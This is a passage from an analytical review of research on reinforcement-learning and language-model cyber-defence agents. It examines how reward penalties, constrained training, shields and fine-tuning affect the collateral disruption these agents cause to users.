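The effect of the penalty is harder to determine when there is an attacker. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares agents trained on five reward functions. Two are dense, giving the agent feedback at almost every step, and three are sparse, giving feedback only in the best or worst states of the network.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
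|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machine | +1 if the attacker has taken no further machine and is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every machine | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each machine the attacker holds | Not tested |
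| Complex dense negative | The same, and −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

Only the complex dense reward penalises the agent for restoring a machine. For each reward and setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from scratch and ran the trained policies for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In Yawning Titan, the more abstract simulator, the network was a line of 2 to 50 machines, and the attacker tried to spread in 90% of steps and always succeeded. In MiniCAGE, the attacker was B-line, which heads straight for the operational server.

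Total reward can't be used to compare agents trained on different rewards, so they devised a common measure, the ground-truth score. At each step *t* it is

Score(*t*) = max(*m*ₜ during the step, *m*ₜ at the end of the step)

where *m* is the number of machines the attacker holds. Simulators usually count only at the end. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores one within the same step, the usual count is two and the ground-truth score is three. A lower score is better. For tail risk they took the average score in the worst 5% of evaluation runs, a measure that financial analysts call conditional value at risk. Neither measure counts an interrupted user.

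In Yawning Titan, agents trained on sparse rewards defended clearly better than those trained on dense rewards, with one exception. Averaged over all network sizes and turn orders, the attacker held 2.0 machines against agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, 2.7 against those trained on the sparse positive reward, and 6.2 and 6.3 against the two kinds of dense agent. The ranking was the same in the worst 5% of runs. The exception was the sparse negative reward, at 10.3 machines. Bates and colleagues explain that this reward gives a signal only when a disaster occurs, so the agent has less to learn from as it improves and meets fewer disasters.

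The sparse agents don't seem to have done better merely because positive rewards work better than penalties. Subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward at every step, so that the agent received only zeros and penalties, gave almost the same results on a ten-machine network. A dense reward rewritten in positive numbers did about as badly as the original dense reward.

### Did the agents without a charge restore less?

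Bates and colleagues were surprised to find that sparse rewards can produce agents that use disruptive actions sparingly, even without a penalty for those actions. The figures come from MiniCAGE and are averages per 100-step episode, except for the first two rows, which show machines held per step.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse negative | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
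| Ground-truth score | 1.29 | 2.77 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Score in the worst 5% | 3.11 | 3.64 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 4.93 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker gained control of a server | 1.6 | 13.8 | 6.7 | 29.9 |
| Restores of user machines | 62.9 | 6.7 | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restores of servers | 3.4 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 69.3 |
| All restores | 66.3 | 28.6 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

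The standard agents, which were penalised for restores, made 86 of them in 100 steps. The sparse positive agents, which were not penalised for restores, made 66. That is still hardly restraint, since each restore takes a machine down, but the two groups differed sharply in which machines they restored. The standard agents mostly restored servers, while the sparse positive agents restored the users' machines where B-line starts and so rarely had to restore a server.

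This matters more to bystanders than the total. If one person uses each user machine and 20 people use each server, the sparse positive agents would interrupt about 130 people per episode, counting repeats, and the standard agents about 1,400. The 20 is invented, but the sparse agents interrupt fewer people as long as restoring a server disturbs at least 0.7 times as many people as restoring a user's machine.

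Bates and colleagues attribute the standard agents' behaviour to the relative size of the penalties in the reward. The reward penalises one restore as much as ten steps of an intruder on a user's machine, so the agent tends to leave the intruder there and then has to restore servers repeatedly as the attacker reaches them. On this account, the penalty meant to protect users moved the disruption to the servers that most people share.

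Other results in the same table favour the standard reward. Its agents let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.03 times per episode, against 0.28 for the sparse positive agents, about nine times as often. In the worst 5% of runs, the attacker held 2.02 machines against the standard agents and 3.11 against the sparse positive ones. When Bates and colleagues repeated the training with a different algorithm, these figures were 2.32 and 2.97. Their claim that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies therefore holds for their Yawning Titan results but not for MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two. The advantage in average score on MiniCAGE is also slight, 1.29 against 1.41, with confidence intervals that just overlap.

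They offer two explanations. The sparse agents may simply have explored too little, which better tuning might fix. Or the standard agents may have found the best way to protect one server regardless of the harm to the rest, by sacrificing the others and keeping the attacker busy near the target. They write that this strategy "seems untenable for real-world cyber defence", but a factory manager might disagree. The choice in these figures is between one extra disruption of the operational server in every four episodes and 66 extra server restores in every episode. Which is worse depends on how much harm a stoppage does and who is using the servers.

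The finding about sparing use doesn't hold up in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first, which is the simulator's normal order, both the sparse positive and the sparse positive-negative agents restored a machine in all 100 steps, while the agents penalised for restoring made 81 restores. If the attacker strikes nine times in ten and restoring carries no penalty, the surest way to end each step with a clean network is to restore every time. When the defender moved first and could set decoys, the sparse positive agents made fewer than one restore per episode because decoys were a better option, and they placed one in nearly every other step.

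A sparse reward gives an agent no reason to avoid a needless restore, because the agent earns the same +1 for a clean network whether it has restored ten machines or none. Both attackers in these experiments were relentless. Bates and colleagues did not test the sparse agents on a quiet network, where the competition entrants trained on the standard reward behaved well. That is the most important missing test for collateral harm, because most real networks are quiet most of the time.

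The MiniCAGE comparison also does not show that penalising restores backfires. The standard reward differs from the sparse ones in every term, and any of those differences could have caused the server restores. The closest to a clean test is the comparison between the two dense rewards in Yawning Titan. Both deduct one point for each machine the attacker holds, but only the complex one also penalises actions.

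| Who moves first | Restores per 100 steps, no charge | Restores per 100 steps, with charges |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 88 | 81 |
| Defender | 60 | 41 |
| Varies | 89 | 81 |

With the penalties, agents restored 8%, 31% and 10% less often. The reward also penalised decoys and idleness, so the restore penalty may not explain the whole drop. The effect on security is unclear. On ten machines, the penalised agents let the attacker hold more machines in all three orders, but on 50 machines they let it hold fewer. The averages over all network sizes are unreliable, because the published tables include an average of 8.73 machines lost on a network of five. The drop in restores is still the study's most direct evidence on whether penalising an action reduces it, and it suggests a modest reduction.

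### Adding a bonus, or adjusting the agent afterwards

If a reward has the wrong priorities, a developer can rewrite it and retrain the agent, or leave the agent as it is and correct its choices while it runs. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a modified CAGE 2.

They added three critical servers, for authentication, a database and a web front end, but excluded them from the ordinary reward, so an agent trained on that reward alone has no incentive to protect them. They wanted to find the best way to train the agent to pursue one of three goals: confidentiality, integrity (stopping unauthorised changes to data) or availability. Availability, the goal most relevant here, depends on all three servers.

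The training-time method adds a bonus to the reward:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ(CAGE) + *λ* · *r*ₜ(goal)

The CAGE part is rescaled to a standard range. The goal part is 1 if the agent's action serves the chosen goal and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* sets the size of this bonus. Mujtaba and colleagues tried values of *λ* up to 3.

The other method leaves the trained policy alone. It builds a second policy by scoring every available action for its effect on the goal and giving the best-scoring actions the highest probability. It then mixes the two:

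*π*(*a*) = (1 − *α*) · *π*(trained)(*a*) + *α* · *π*(goal)(*a*)

If the trained policy would restore the database server with probability 0.1 and the goal policy would do so with probability 0.7, the agent restores it with probability 0.4 at *α* = 0.5. An operator can change *α* during an incident without retraining. Mixing makes an unwanted action less likely but does not rule it out. At *α* = 0.5, an action that the trained policy takes 80% of the time and the goal policy never takes still happens 40% of the time.

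A third version switches between the two policies. *α* is 1 if the agent observes that the attacker has hit a critical server, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore ignores the goal until some damage has occurred, and reacts a step late.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained five agents for each method and ran each for 100 episodes on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts. Their alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the goal. With *λ* = 3, the bonus produced an average score across the three goals of 0.91 on the smallest network, falling to 0.83, 0.45 and 0.09 as the networks grew. The switching agent scored about 0.52 on every network, and an agent run entirely by the goal policy scored 1.00.

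On the smallest network, the bonus was the best of these methods. Agents trained with it earned moderately less ordinary reward but kept the attacker away from the critical servers, even when they faced direct attackers they had not met in training. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus failed on larger networks because the agent had too many actions to explore (673 on the largest network, compared with 178 on the smallest) and so rarely came across the bonus. They did not test this. They also used the same training settings for the bonus-trained agents as for the ordinary ones, and better settings might have delayed the collapse.

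The methods that worked at every size substantially reduced ordinary reward, which is negative and better when closer to zero. These are the results for availability against an attacker that targeted the critical servers.

| Hosts | Alignment with bonus | Reward, no goal added | Reward, bonus | Reward, switching | Reward, goal policy only | Reward, defender that only monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
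| 16 | 0.89 | −588 | −1,146 | −1,842 | −5,492 | −3,199 |
| 31 | 0.87 | −1,054 | −2,513 | −5,353 | −15,366 | −5,483 |
| 46 | 0.06 | −2,102 | −2,974 | −11,206 | −29,726 | −8,343 |
| 61 | 0.00 | −2,358 | −2,938 | −17,074 | −47,764 | −9,248 |

The fully "aligned" agent always did worse on the ordinary reward than a defender that watched and did nothing. So did the switching agent on the two largest networks, which is hard to reconcile with its description as a balanced and practical solution. The switching agent did much better when the attacker ignored the critical servers. The switch then rarely activated, and on 16 hosts the agent earned about the same reward as one with no goal added.

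### Does the alignment score measure collateral harm?

An availability goal sounds like a goal of keeping users connected. To see what it measures, one has to go back to the formula that Mujtaba and colleagues adapted. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, define the loss of resilience over a period as

loss = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ (Σₜ *N*ⱼ(*t*)) · cost(*i*, *j*)

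where *i* runs over the three goals, *j* over the critical servers and *t* over the steps. *N*ⱼ(*t*) is 1 if the attacker disrupts server *j* at step *t*, cost(*i*, *j*) is what that disruption costs the goal, and the weights *w*ᵢ express the operator's priorities. Their example happens to be a payroll system, in which employees log in to submit their hours and fetch their payslips.

The formula counts only what the attacker does. If the defender takes the database offline, the employees can't fetch their payslips either, but *N* remains 0. For the alignment score, Mujtaba and colleagues reverse the indicator, so that the agent earns credit when it prevents or repairs an attack on a critical server. One of their examples is restoring a compromised server, though they also state that a restore interrupts service for one step.

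Suppose two defenders each protect a payroll database for ten steps. The first defender initially misses the attack, and the attacker disrupts the server for three steps. The defender restores it in the fourth, and it runs normally for the other six. Employees lose four steps of service, including the one used for the restore. The second defender restores the server in all ten steps, each time removing an attacker who has just broken in and has not yet done any damage. Employees lose all ten steps of service, but the loss of resilience is 0 because the attacker never disrupts the service, and all ten actions count as aligned.

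The example is extreme, but agents that restore in most steps are common in this literature, as in the MiniCAGE figures. An agent could also earn credit with a milder action, such as ending the intruder's processes while the server stays up. Mujtaba and colleagues mention this as a way to preserve availability, but they do not report how often their agents chose each remedy or how long any server was offline. We therefore cannot tell from a score of 1.00 whether the agents caused a great deal of collateral harm or very little.

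The ordinary reward doesn't answer the question either, although it penalises restores. The penalty is at most one point per step, so in a 200-step episode on the smallest network it can account for at most 200 of the 5,492 points that the goal policy lost. Nearly all the rest must come from what the attacker did to machines the agent had stopped defending.

The study establishes how well each method can give an agent a new priority, and that finding also applies to collateral harm. Nobody has yet tried it, but an operator could mix in a policy that steers away from restoring the payroll server on pay day, and could schedule the switch by date to avoid the late reaction.

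### How far a hand-written penalty can go

An agent may learn little from a reward term that it rarely encounters. Bates and colleagues give this as the reason the sparse negative reward did so badly, and Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that it is also why their bonus failed on larger networks. If they are right, penalties on collateral harm may have the same problem, because the worst cases are rare. Pay day, for example, comes once a month, and a simulator with no calendar doesn't include it. A designer who heavily penalises taking down the payroll server on pay day will also have to make sure that the agent encounters that situation often in training.

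The flat penalty has the opposite problem. The agent incurs it constantly, and it probably does reduce the number of restores, but the number of restores is a poor guide to the number of people interrupted. An obvious fix is to scale the penalty by the number of users. At 0.05 points per user, the agent would lose one point for restoring a server with 20 people on it, as now, and ten for restoring one with 200, as much as for a step in which the attacker disrupts the factory's operational server. Somebody has to decide whether that equivalence is right. Designers face the same kind of decision when they set the weight of a general side-effect penalty, or when they instead count disruption separately and choose a cap for it.

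Using a language model to set the reward doesn't remove the decision about how heavily to penalise disruption. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite the reward for a defender that could only place or remove decoys. The experts' version deducted 20 points for placing a decoy. For a more "proactive" defender, the model's proposals included one that added 20 points for the same action and another that deducted 5. The agents may well have defended effectively with these numbers, but a 40-point change in response to one adjective gives little confidence that a model would weigh an hour without payroll any more reliably than a person would.

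An experiment using existing methods would settle much of this. It would train agents on three versions of the standard CAGE 2 reward: one with the current restore penalty, one without it, and one with a penalty for each user interrupted. It would then count the users each agent cut off, both under attack and on a quiet network with misleading alerts. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence suggests that penalising disruption modestly reduces how often an agent acts, but does not show whom the remaining actions hurt.

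## Can training keep disruption within a fixed limit?

A designer who penalises disruption in the reward has to decide how many points to deduct for each restore. An operator may find it easier to set a maximum, such as 50 restores a day. Constrained reinforcement learning takes that maximum and adjusts the penalty during training to keep the agent within it.

### How a limit becomes a price

The method leaves disruption out of the reward and counts it separately. For each kind of disruption *k*, the designer defines a cost, such as 1 whenever the agent restores a machine, and a limit *B*ₖ on the total for an episode, meaning one complete run of the simulation. Training then looks for the policy *π* that solves

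maximise *J*ᵣ(*π*) subject to *J*ₖ(*π*) ≤ *B*ₖ for every *k*

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward and *J*ₖ the expected total of cost *k*. Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the usual approach combines the reward and the limits in one expression, the Lagrangian:

*L*(*π*, *λ*) = *J*ᵣ(*π*) − Σₖ *λ*ₖ (*J*ₖ(*π*) − *B*ₖ)

Each *λ*ₖ acts as a price for one unit of cost *k*. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy at the current prices, and then the program adjusts each price according to how far the last batch of episodes was above or below the limit:

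*λ*ₖ ← max(0, *λ*ₖ + *η* · (average cost − *B*ₖ))

Suppose the limit is 50 restores, the step size *η* is 0.01 and the price starts at zero. The restore counts below are invented.

| Batch | Price of a restore | Average restores | Adjustment | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 350 | 0.01 × 300 = +3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 150 | 0.01 × 100 = +1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 30 | 0.01 × (−20) = −0.2 | 3.8 |

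The agent restores freely in the first batch because restores carry no penalty yet. By the third batch, it is below the limit and the penalty starts to fall slowly. Even if the agent stopped restoring altogether, the penalty would drop by only 0.5 per batch and take eight batches to reach zero. An agent can therefore stay well under its limit for a long time, holding back restores that the limit would allow.

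If the penalty stayed at 1 throughout, it would be the same as the flat restore penalty in the CAGE 2 reward. A proof shows that, for simple problems, adjusting the penalties leads to the best policy within the limits. The proof does not cover neural networks that receive information about only part of the computer network they defend, so the method has to be tested experimentally for cyber defenders.

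A shield is a fixed check that enforces the same limit by counting restores during each episode and blocking the 51st. It needs no training, so it works from the first episode, but it doesn't help the agent choose which 50 restores to make.

### The safety-contract experiment

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) combines penalties with a shield in CAGE 4, where five defenders protect a company network for 500 steps. Its "safety contract" sets three limits per episode for the defenders as a team.

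| Limit | What counts towards it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every restore | Machines out of service |
| 10 | A restore made while the defender sees no alert at all | Mistaken responses |
| 20 | Blocking or reopening traffic between zones | Firewall changes that would need approval |

Silva chose these numbers as test values and expects each organisation to set its own. The second count is lenient because it treats a restore as mistaken only if none of the machines the defender watches has an alert. If an alert on a clerk's computer led the defender to restore a healthy payroll server, the restore would not count as mistaken.

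The main comparison is between a defender trained on reward alone and the same defender with three penalties and a shield. An extended version also tracks the attacker's behaviour and how much of each limit is left, and its shield ranks possible actions by predicted risk.

| Defender | Average return | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sleeps | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
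| Acts at random | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| Follows a simple rule (restore on a malware alert) | −8,124 | 116 | 100% |
| Trained on reward alone | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Constrained | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Extended | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The constrained defender exceeded the restore limit in 2 of 600 episodes across three training runs. In two longer runs of 300 episodes each, it exceeded the limit in 0.7% of episodes and averaged 10 restores.

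Silva then tested the result in two more ways. On network layouts not used in training, the constrained defender stayed within the restore limit in all 120 episodes, with an average of 15 restores, while the reward-only defender again exceeded it every time. In the second test, a learning attacker trained for 20 rounds against a frozen copy of each defender. At worst, the reward-only defender scored 1,147 points below its first-round result, and the constrained defender scored 476 below. This test used only one copy of each defender, and the published results give the returns but not whether the limits held. The constrained defender would also be expected to drop less, because it already scored close to the level of doing nothing and the attacker had little protection left to undermine.

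The 0.3% breach rate covers only the restore limit, but an episode must stay within all three limits to satisfy the contract. Silva does not report how often the constrained defender breached the other two. The only breach rates for those limits come from 100 episodes of another variant, in which a learned model predicts breaches and screens the extended defender's actions. That variant exceeded the restore limit in 5% of episodes, the limit on responses without evidence in 8%, and the firewall limit in 31%.

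The average across all episodes was 105 firewall changes, against a limit of 20 per episode, so the episodes that went over must have averaged at least 295. The published formula for the shield suggests how this could happen. Each of the five defenders checks the running total before any of them acts, so two changes in the same step can take the total from 19 to 21. From then on, the formula classes every action as over the limit, even sleeping, and the shield chooses between them mainly by the predicted risk of too many restores. A firewall change need not raise that risk, so the shield may allow it. Shields need testing for faults, like any other software.

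### No better than doing nothing

In CAGE 4, the reward deducts points for work that simulated users lose, services they cannot reach and damage the attacker does. The constrained defender scored 200 points lower than one that took no action in any episode. This gap could be chance, because returns vary so much between episodes, but there is no sign that the constrained defender protected anyone. The inactive defender also satisfies all three limits perfectly, and it scored higher in the worst tenth of episodes, at −8,984 against −9,694. Neither defender had a "catastrophic" episode, meaning one in which the average alert level passed a set threshold, though Silva counts this in the constrained defender's favour.

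Silva acknowledges the loss of return but argues that it is necessary, because no organisation could deploy a defender that exceeds its limits in every episode. This is a fair objection to the reward-only defender, but it does not justify deploying the constrained one, whose users fared about as badly as they would have with no defender.

Published CAGE 4 defenders score far higher, at about −193 for the best learned entry in the competition and −113 for the best hand-written one. Silva uses these scores only as reference points, because the new defenders ran through different software and the published results did not include restore counts. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* removes much of the doubt about the comparison by reporting that doing nothing scored −6,593 in the standard setup. This is close to Silva's −6,792, so the two scales appear to match.

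The same audit found that KEEP, the learned defender that scored −193, ordered an average of 77 restores per episode. H-MARL Expert, a later learned defender that scored −136 in the audit's runs, averaged 37. Neither had a limit on restores. Against a harsher attacker, H-MARL Expert lost six times as many points but still averaged only 41 restores. Some episodes may have gone over 50, and the audit gives no comparable count of firewall changes. Even so, a learned defender with no limit on restores can average fewer than 50 and lose about one-fiftieth as many points as the constrained one.

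The length of training is probably part of the explanation. Silva's main runs lasted 200 episodes. When the audit retrained KEEP from scratch, KEEP averaged about −2,210 after 500 episodes and between −317 and −190 after 10,000. Silva's defender had little chance to learn which restores are worthwhile in 200 episodes, so its 355 restores per episode may reflect inexperience more than the lack of a limit.

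The figure of 355 may also overstate the disruption. Silva counts the actions that the policy chose, but CAGE 4 silently discards an order to a defender that is still busy with an earlier action. A restore keeps a defender busy for five steps, so the random defender's 426 restores would have filled 85% of the five defenders' time if they had all run. That is unlikely for a defender that chooses at random between restores and many shorter actions, so some of the counted restores probably never ran.

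### Price or shield?

The constrained defender had a penalty meant to teach it to stay under 50 restores, and a shield that would stop it if it didn't. Silva never tested either one alone and lists both tests as future work, but the published procedure gives some clues about their separate effects.

Running the shield during training hides the excess restores that are supposed to raise the penalty per restore, because the program adjusts that penalty using only the restores that get past the shield. Five defenders can act in the same step when one restore is left, so the total can reach at most 54, which is 4 over the limit. The penalty can then rise by at most 0.01 × 4, or 0.04, per batch. In the worked example, it rose by 3 after the first batch.

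The 600 scored episodes also appear to be the training episodes, because the paper gives 200 as both the length of training and the number of episodes scored per run. If so, two breaches could have raised the penalty for a restore to at most 0.08 points, less than a tenth of the one point that the CAGE 4 reward already deducts for a restore. The defender would also have kept to the limit almost from its first episode, when it had learned nothing and presumably acted much like the random defender, so only the shield could have kept it within the limit.

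The extended defender's figures fit the same explanation. Its average of 48.2 is what we would expect if it kept restoring until the shield stopped it. The 13.8% of episodes over the limit would then have occurred when several defenders used the last restore at once.

The constrained defender's average of 15.5 restores is harder to explain, because a shield on restores alone would let it reach 50. The defender may have learned from the ordinary reward to restore less. The limit on responses without evidence could also have reduced restores, since after ten such responses the shield blocks any restore while no alert is visible. A plot of the penalty weights over training would help, but Silva does not report one. The drop from 100% to 0.3% is good evidence that a shield can enforce a limit on restores, but weak evidence that the defender learned restraint.

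### Checking actions with a logical solver

An earlier approach tried to ensure that each action was acceptable before the agent took it. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, paired a learning agent with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The agent proposes an action, and the solver looks for a way to carry it out that meets every requirement. If there is none, the agent receives a penalty and proposes something else, so it learns from the rejected action without affecting the network.

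The tests used simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices. Detectors gave each device a risk score, and the agent chose how many detectors to run and the score at which to wipe and reinstall a device. Before each action, the solver checked that the detectors would not use too much energy and that every device had enough of them. The agent's rewards were 17% to 70% higher with this check than without it, and the attacker reached its goal in fewer than 1% of cases.

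The requirement on collateral harm capped the loss from wiping healthy devices. The agent could check this cap only after wiping a device, because in this simulation wiping is the only way it can find out whether the device was compromised. The penalty for breaking the cap therefore came after the harm was done. Dutta and colleagues do not report how often the agent broke the cap.

The same difficulty applies to any check that runs before an action, including a shield. Such a check can guarantee only conditions that depend on facts available at the time. It cannot guarantee "Never take down a healthy server", because the defender has only an uncertain estimate of which servers are healthy. A solver or a shield could enforce "Never take down the payroll server on pay day without asking a person", since that rule depends only on the date and the name of the machine. However, an intruder on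 that server on pay day would then stay in place until somebody answers.

### What a limit on averages allows

The penalty update responds to the average disruption across a batch of episodes, and Silva notes that it does not directly control how often a single episode exceeds the limit. The theory of constrained decision-making shows how often single episodes can exceed the limit even when the average stays within it.

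Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, proves results about the form of the best response to several kinds of intrusion. The work uses threshold strategies, in which the defender acts once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a certain level. A limit on average disruption complicates this form. It is a standard result that, with one such limit, the best policy may have to switch at random between two simpler ones.

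Suppose a bold policy restores whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 20% and averages 80 restores per episode, while a cautious policy restores only above 60% and averages 30. If the limit is an average of 50 per episode, the best mixture uses the bold policy 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. An agent that picks one of the policies at the start of each episode meets this limit exactly, but it makes about 80 restores in two out of five episodes. A policy can therefore be optimal under the constraint and still often make more than 50 restores in an episode.

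The average can also hide rare disasters. Nine days without a restore and one day with 500 also average 50 a day, so the penalty would not change. The extended defender includes a term meant to give extra weight to the worst 10% of episodes, but the term is calculated from the reward rather than from disruption. The published version also subtracts this term from the learning signal instead of adding it, so the worst episode in each batch of eight counts for 10% less than it otherwise would.

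A shield that caps the number of restores per episode would prevent the day with 500 restores. It would not prevent a single restore of the payroll server an hour before the bank's deadline, because each restore counts the same at any hour, as it does under a flat penalty. A cap can even add to the harm if false alerts use up all 50 restores in the morning, because the shield will then block the restore needed to respond to a real attack on the payroll server in the afternoon.

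A total also doesn't measure how disruption is distributed among users. If a restore takes a server out of service for five steps, restoring the same server 50 times would shut out its users for half of a 500-step episode. Restoring 50 machines once each would shut out each machine's users for 1% of the episode. Both cases total 50 restores and comply with the limit.

One fix is to count the hours each group of users loses and give each group its own limit. The mathematics already allows this, because *k* can stand for groups such as payroll clerks, nurses or night-shift staff as well as for kinds of action. But the weight on a group's lost hours rises only after the agent has cut that group off too often, so limits for small groups have the same weakness as penalties for rare events.

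## Can examples of good responses teach restraint?

Penalties and limits work poorly for situations that an agent seldom meets in training. Supervised fine-tuning can avoid that problem. A developer trains an existing language model further on pairs of inputs and the answers it ought to give, and can write as many examples of a rare situation, such as pay-day, as the model needs. Whether the model learns restraint depends largely on whether any of those answers show it.

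### What the model copies

For a cyber defender, the input *x* describes the network, the alerts and anything the defender has done so far. The target answer *y* is the text of the right next action, split into tokens (words or parts of words). Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

*L* = −Σₖ ln *p*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the *k*-th token of the target, given the input and the tokens before it. If the target begins with "Isolate" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, the word adds 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.02 it adds 3.9.

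The loss in this formula does not depend on what an action does to the network. Suppose the right answer is to isolate an idle test machine, and the model gives that machine's name a probability of one half. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a second idle machine or to the payroll server.

When several training examples have the same input but different answers, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. If analysts isolated the server in six out of ten cases that looked alike, the model learns a probability of 0.6, and a system that always takes the most likely answer will isolate it in all ten. If every answer in the training set contains an action, the model learns to act on every alert. It can still learn to prefer a mild remedy to a drastic one, but it can't learn that some alerts need no remedy.

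### The 68,000 pairs

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, built the training set that most of this work relies on. They ran attacks on a test network and wrote 500 pairs from the logs, choosing the answers by hand. They then had two large models, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, generate similar pairs for other systems and attacks until they had 68,000. They used these to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. They meant the model to advise human operators, who should check its proposals in most cases.

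Some answers in the set give the next action, and others give the state of the recovery after an action. That state has six yes-or-no entries, which record whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. The planner starts with all six at "no" and stops when all are "yes".

At each step the model proposes three actions. For each one it predicts the next state, proposes a follow-up action, and continues until the recovery is complete. It does this three times per action, and the planner picks the action with the lowest average number of steps:

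*Q*(*s*, *a*) = 1 + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *J*(*s′*)

Here *J*(*s′*) is the predicted number of steps remaining from state *s′*. For the payroll alert, a port scan followed by a remote login, we assume that each unfinished stage takes one step.

| Proposed action | Stages it completes | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server and examine its logs | Containment, assessment | 1 + 4 = 5 |
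| Examine the logs while the server runs | Assessment | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Leave the server alone | None | 1 + 6 = 7 |

The planner would isolate the server, even though the login may belong to the backup job. Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that leaves the expected remaining time unchanged, so on these assumptions, leaving a healthy server alone counts as a hallucination.

Hammar and colleagues also prove that the planner will avoid hallucinated actions if at least one of its candidates is useful and the model predicts states accurately enough. The required accuracy is high. If recovery takes at most six steps and each useful action shortens it by one step, the errors in the predicted probabilities must add up to less than about 1.2%. They infer from their results that the conditions did not fully hold. The guarantee also concerns only whether an action brings recovery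 closer, so it would not protect a healthy server from isolation even if the conditions were met.

The test score is the number of steps to full recovery, and an action counts as two steps if any part of it is unnecessary. Needlessly isolating the payroll server therefore adds no more to the score than needlessly looking at a log file.

| Model | Recovery time (steps) | Failed recoveries (%) |
|---|---|---|
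| Fine-tuned, with planner | 13.46 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.48 |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.21 |
| Fine-tuned, no planner | 20.87 | 7.75 |
| Planner, no fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.64 |

The small model recovered 17% faster than the best of the three larger models. Newer models have since outperformed all three. The small model needed both parts of the method, because without the planner the fine-tuned model was slower than all three larger models.

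Hammar and colleagues also report "ineffective actions", at 8.40% for their system and 11.12% for Gemini 2.5. These figures may be counts of wasted steps rather than percentages, because in nearly every row of the results the figure is about five less than the recovery time, and a later paper on the same test data puts the typical response at five actions. If so, the best system spent about 60% of its recovery time on actions the incident did not require. Many of those actions may have been harmless, such as an extra scan, but the results do not separate them from actions that interrupted a service.

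The test set contained 25 attacks and 5 false alarms. The false alarms matter most for restraint, but there is no separate result for them. The overall average is the mean of the averages for four attack datasets, so it isn't clear whether it includes the false alarms.

### Trying the action out first

The planner relies on the model's own predictions of what an action will do. Three systems from 2026 check those predictions against something outside the model. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) fine-tunes a model on 50,000 pairs from the same set and has it predict the alerts that should follow each action. If the real alerts differ, a larger model revises the theory of what the attacker is doing.

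Their prompt includes an instruction to choose an action that "minimizes unnecessary service disruptions", but it also gives the ideal order as containing the attack first and gathering information second, which is the wrong order for an alert that may be false. The score, where lower is better, measures speed and success. It reflects harm to unaffected services only if the judge, GPT-5.2, considers a step superfluous, in which case a needless isolation adds two points. A failed recovery scores 20, about 15 more than a clean five-step plan, so a system tuned to this score is likely to isolate too much rather than too little.

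The training material in this work does include quiet periods. When Gao and colleagues tested how well the model predicted alerts, 15.6% of the cases were normal activity. The model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed and mistaken predictions, was 0.57 on these cases, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common kinds of attack. They attribute the lower score to false alarms following no pattern. They did not report how well the model decides what to do about a false alarm, which is a different task from predicting one.

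The other two systems run proposed actions in a digital twin, a working copy of the affected network. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) used a copy with five servers. Each action's penalty is the time it takes to run there, plus an amount for the delay to other machines awaiting recovery. An action that will not run has an infinite penalty. The system recovered the network in about 90% of trials, while the larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in fewer than 75%. These figures measure only speed and success. If a firewall rule evicts the attacker but also cuts off a healthy mail server, the users' lost mail does not increase the penalty.

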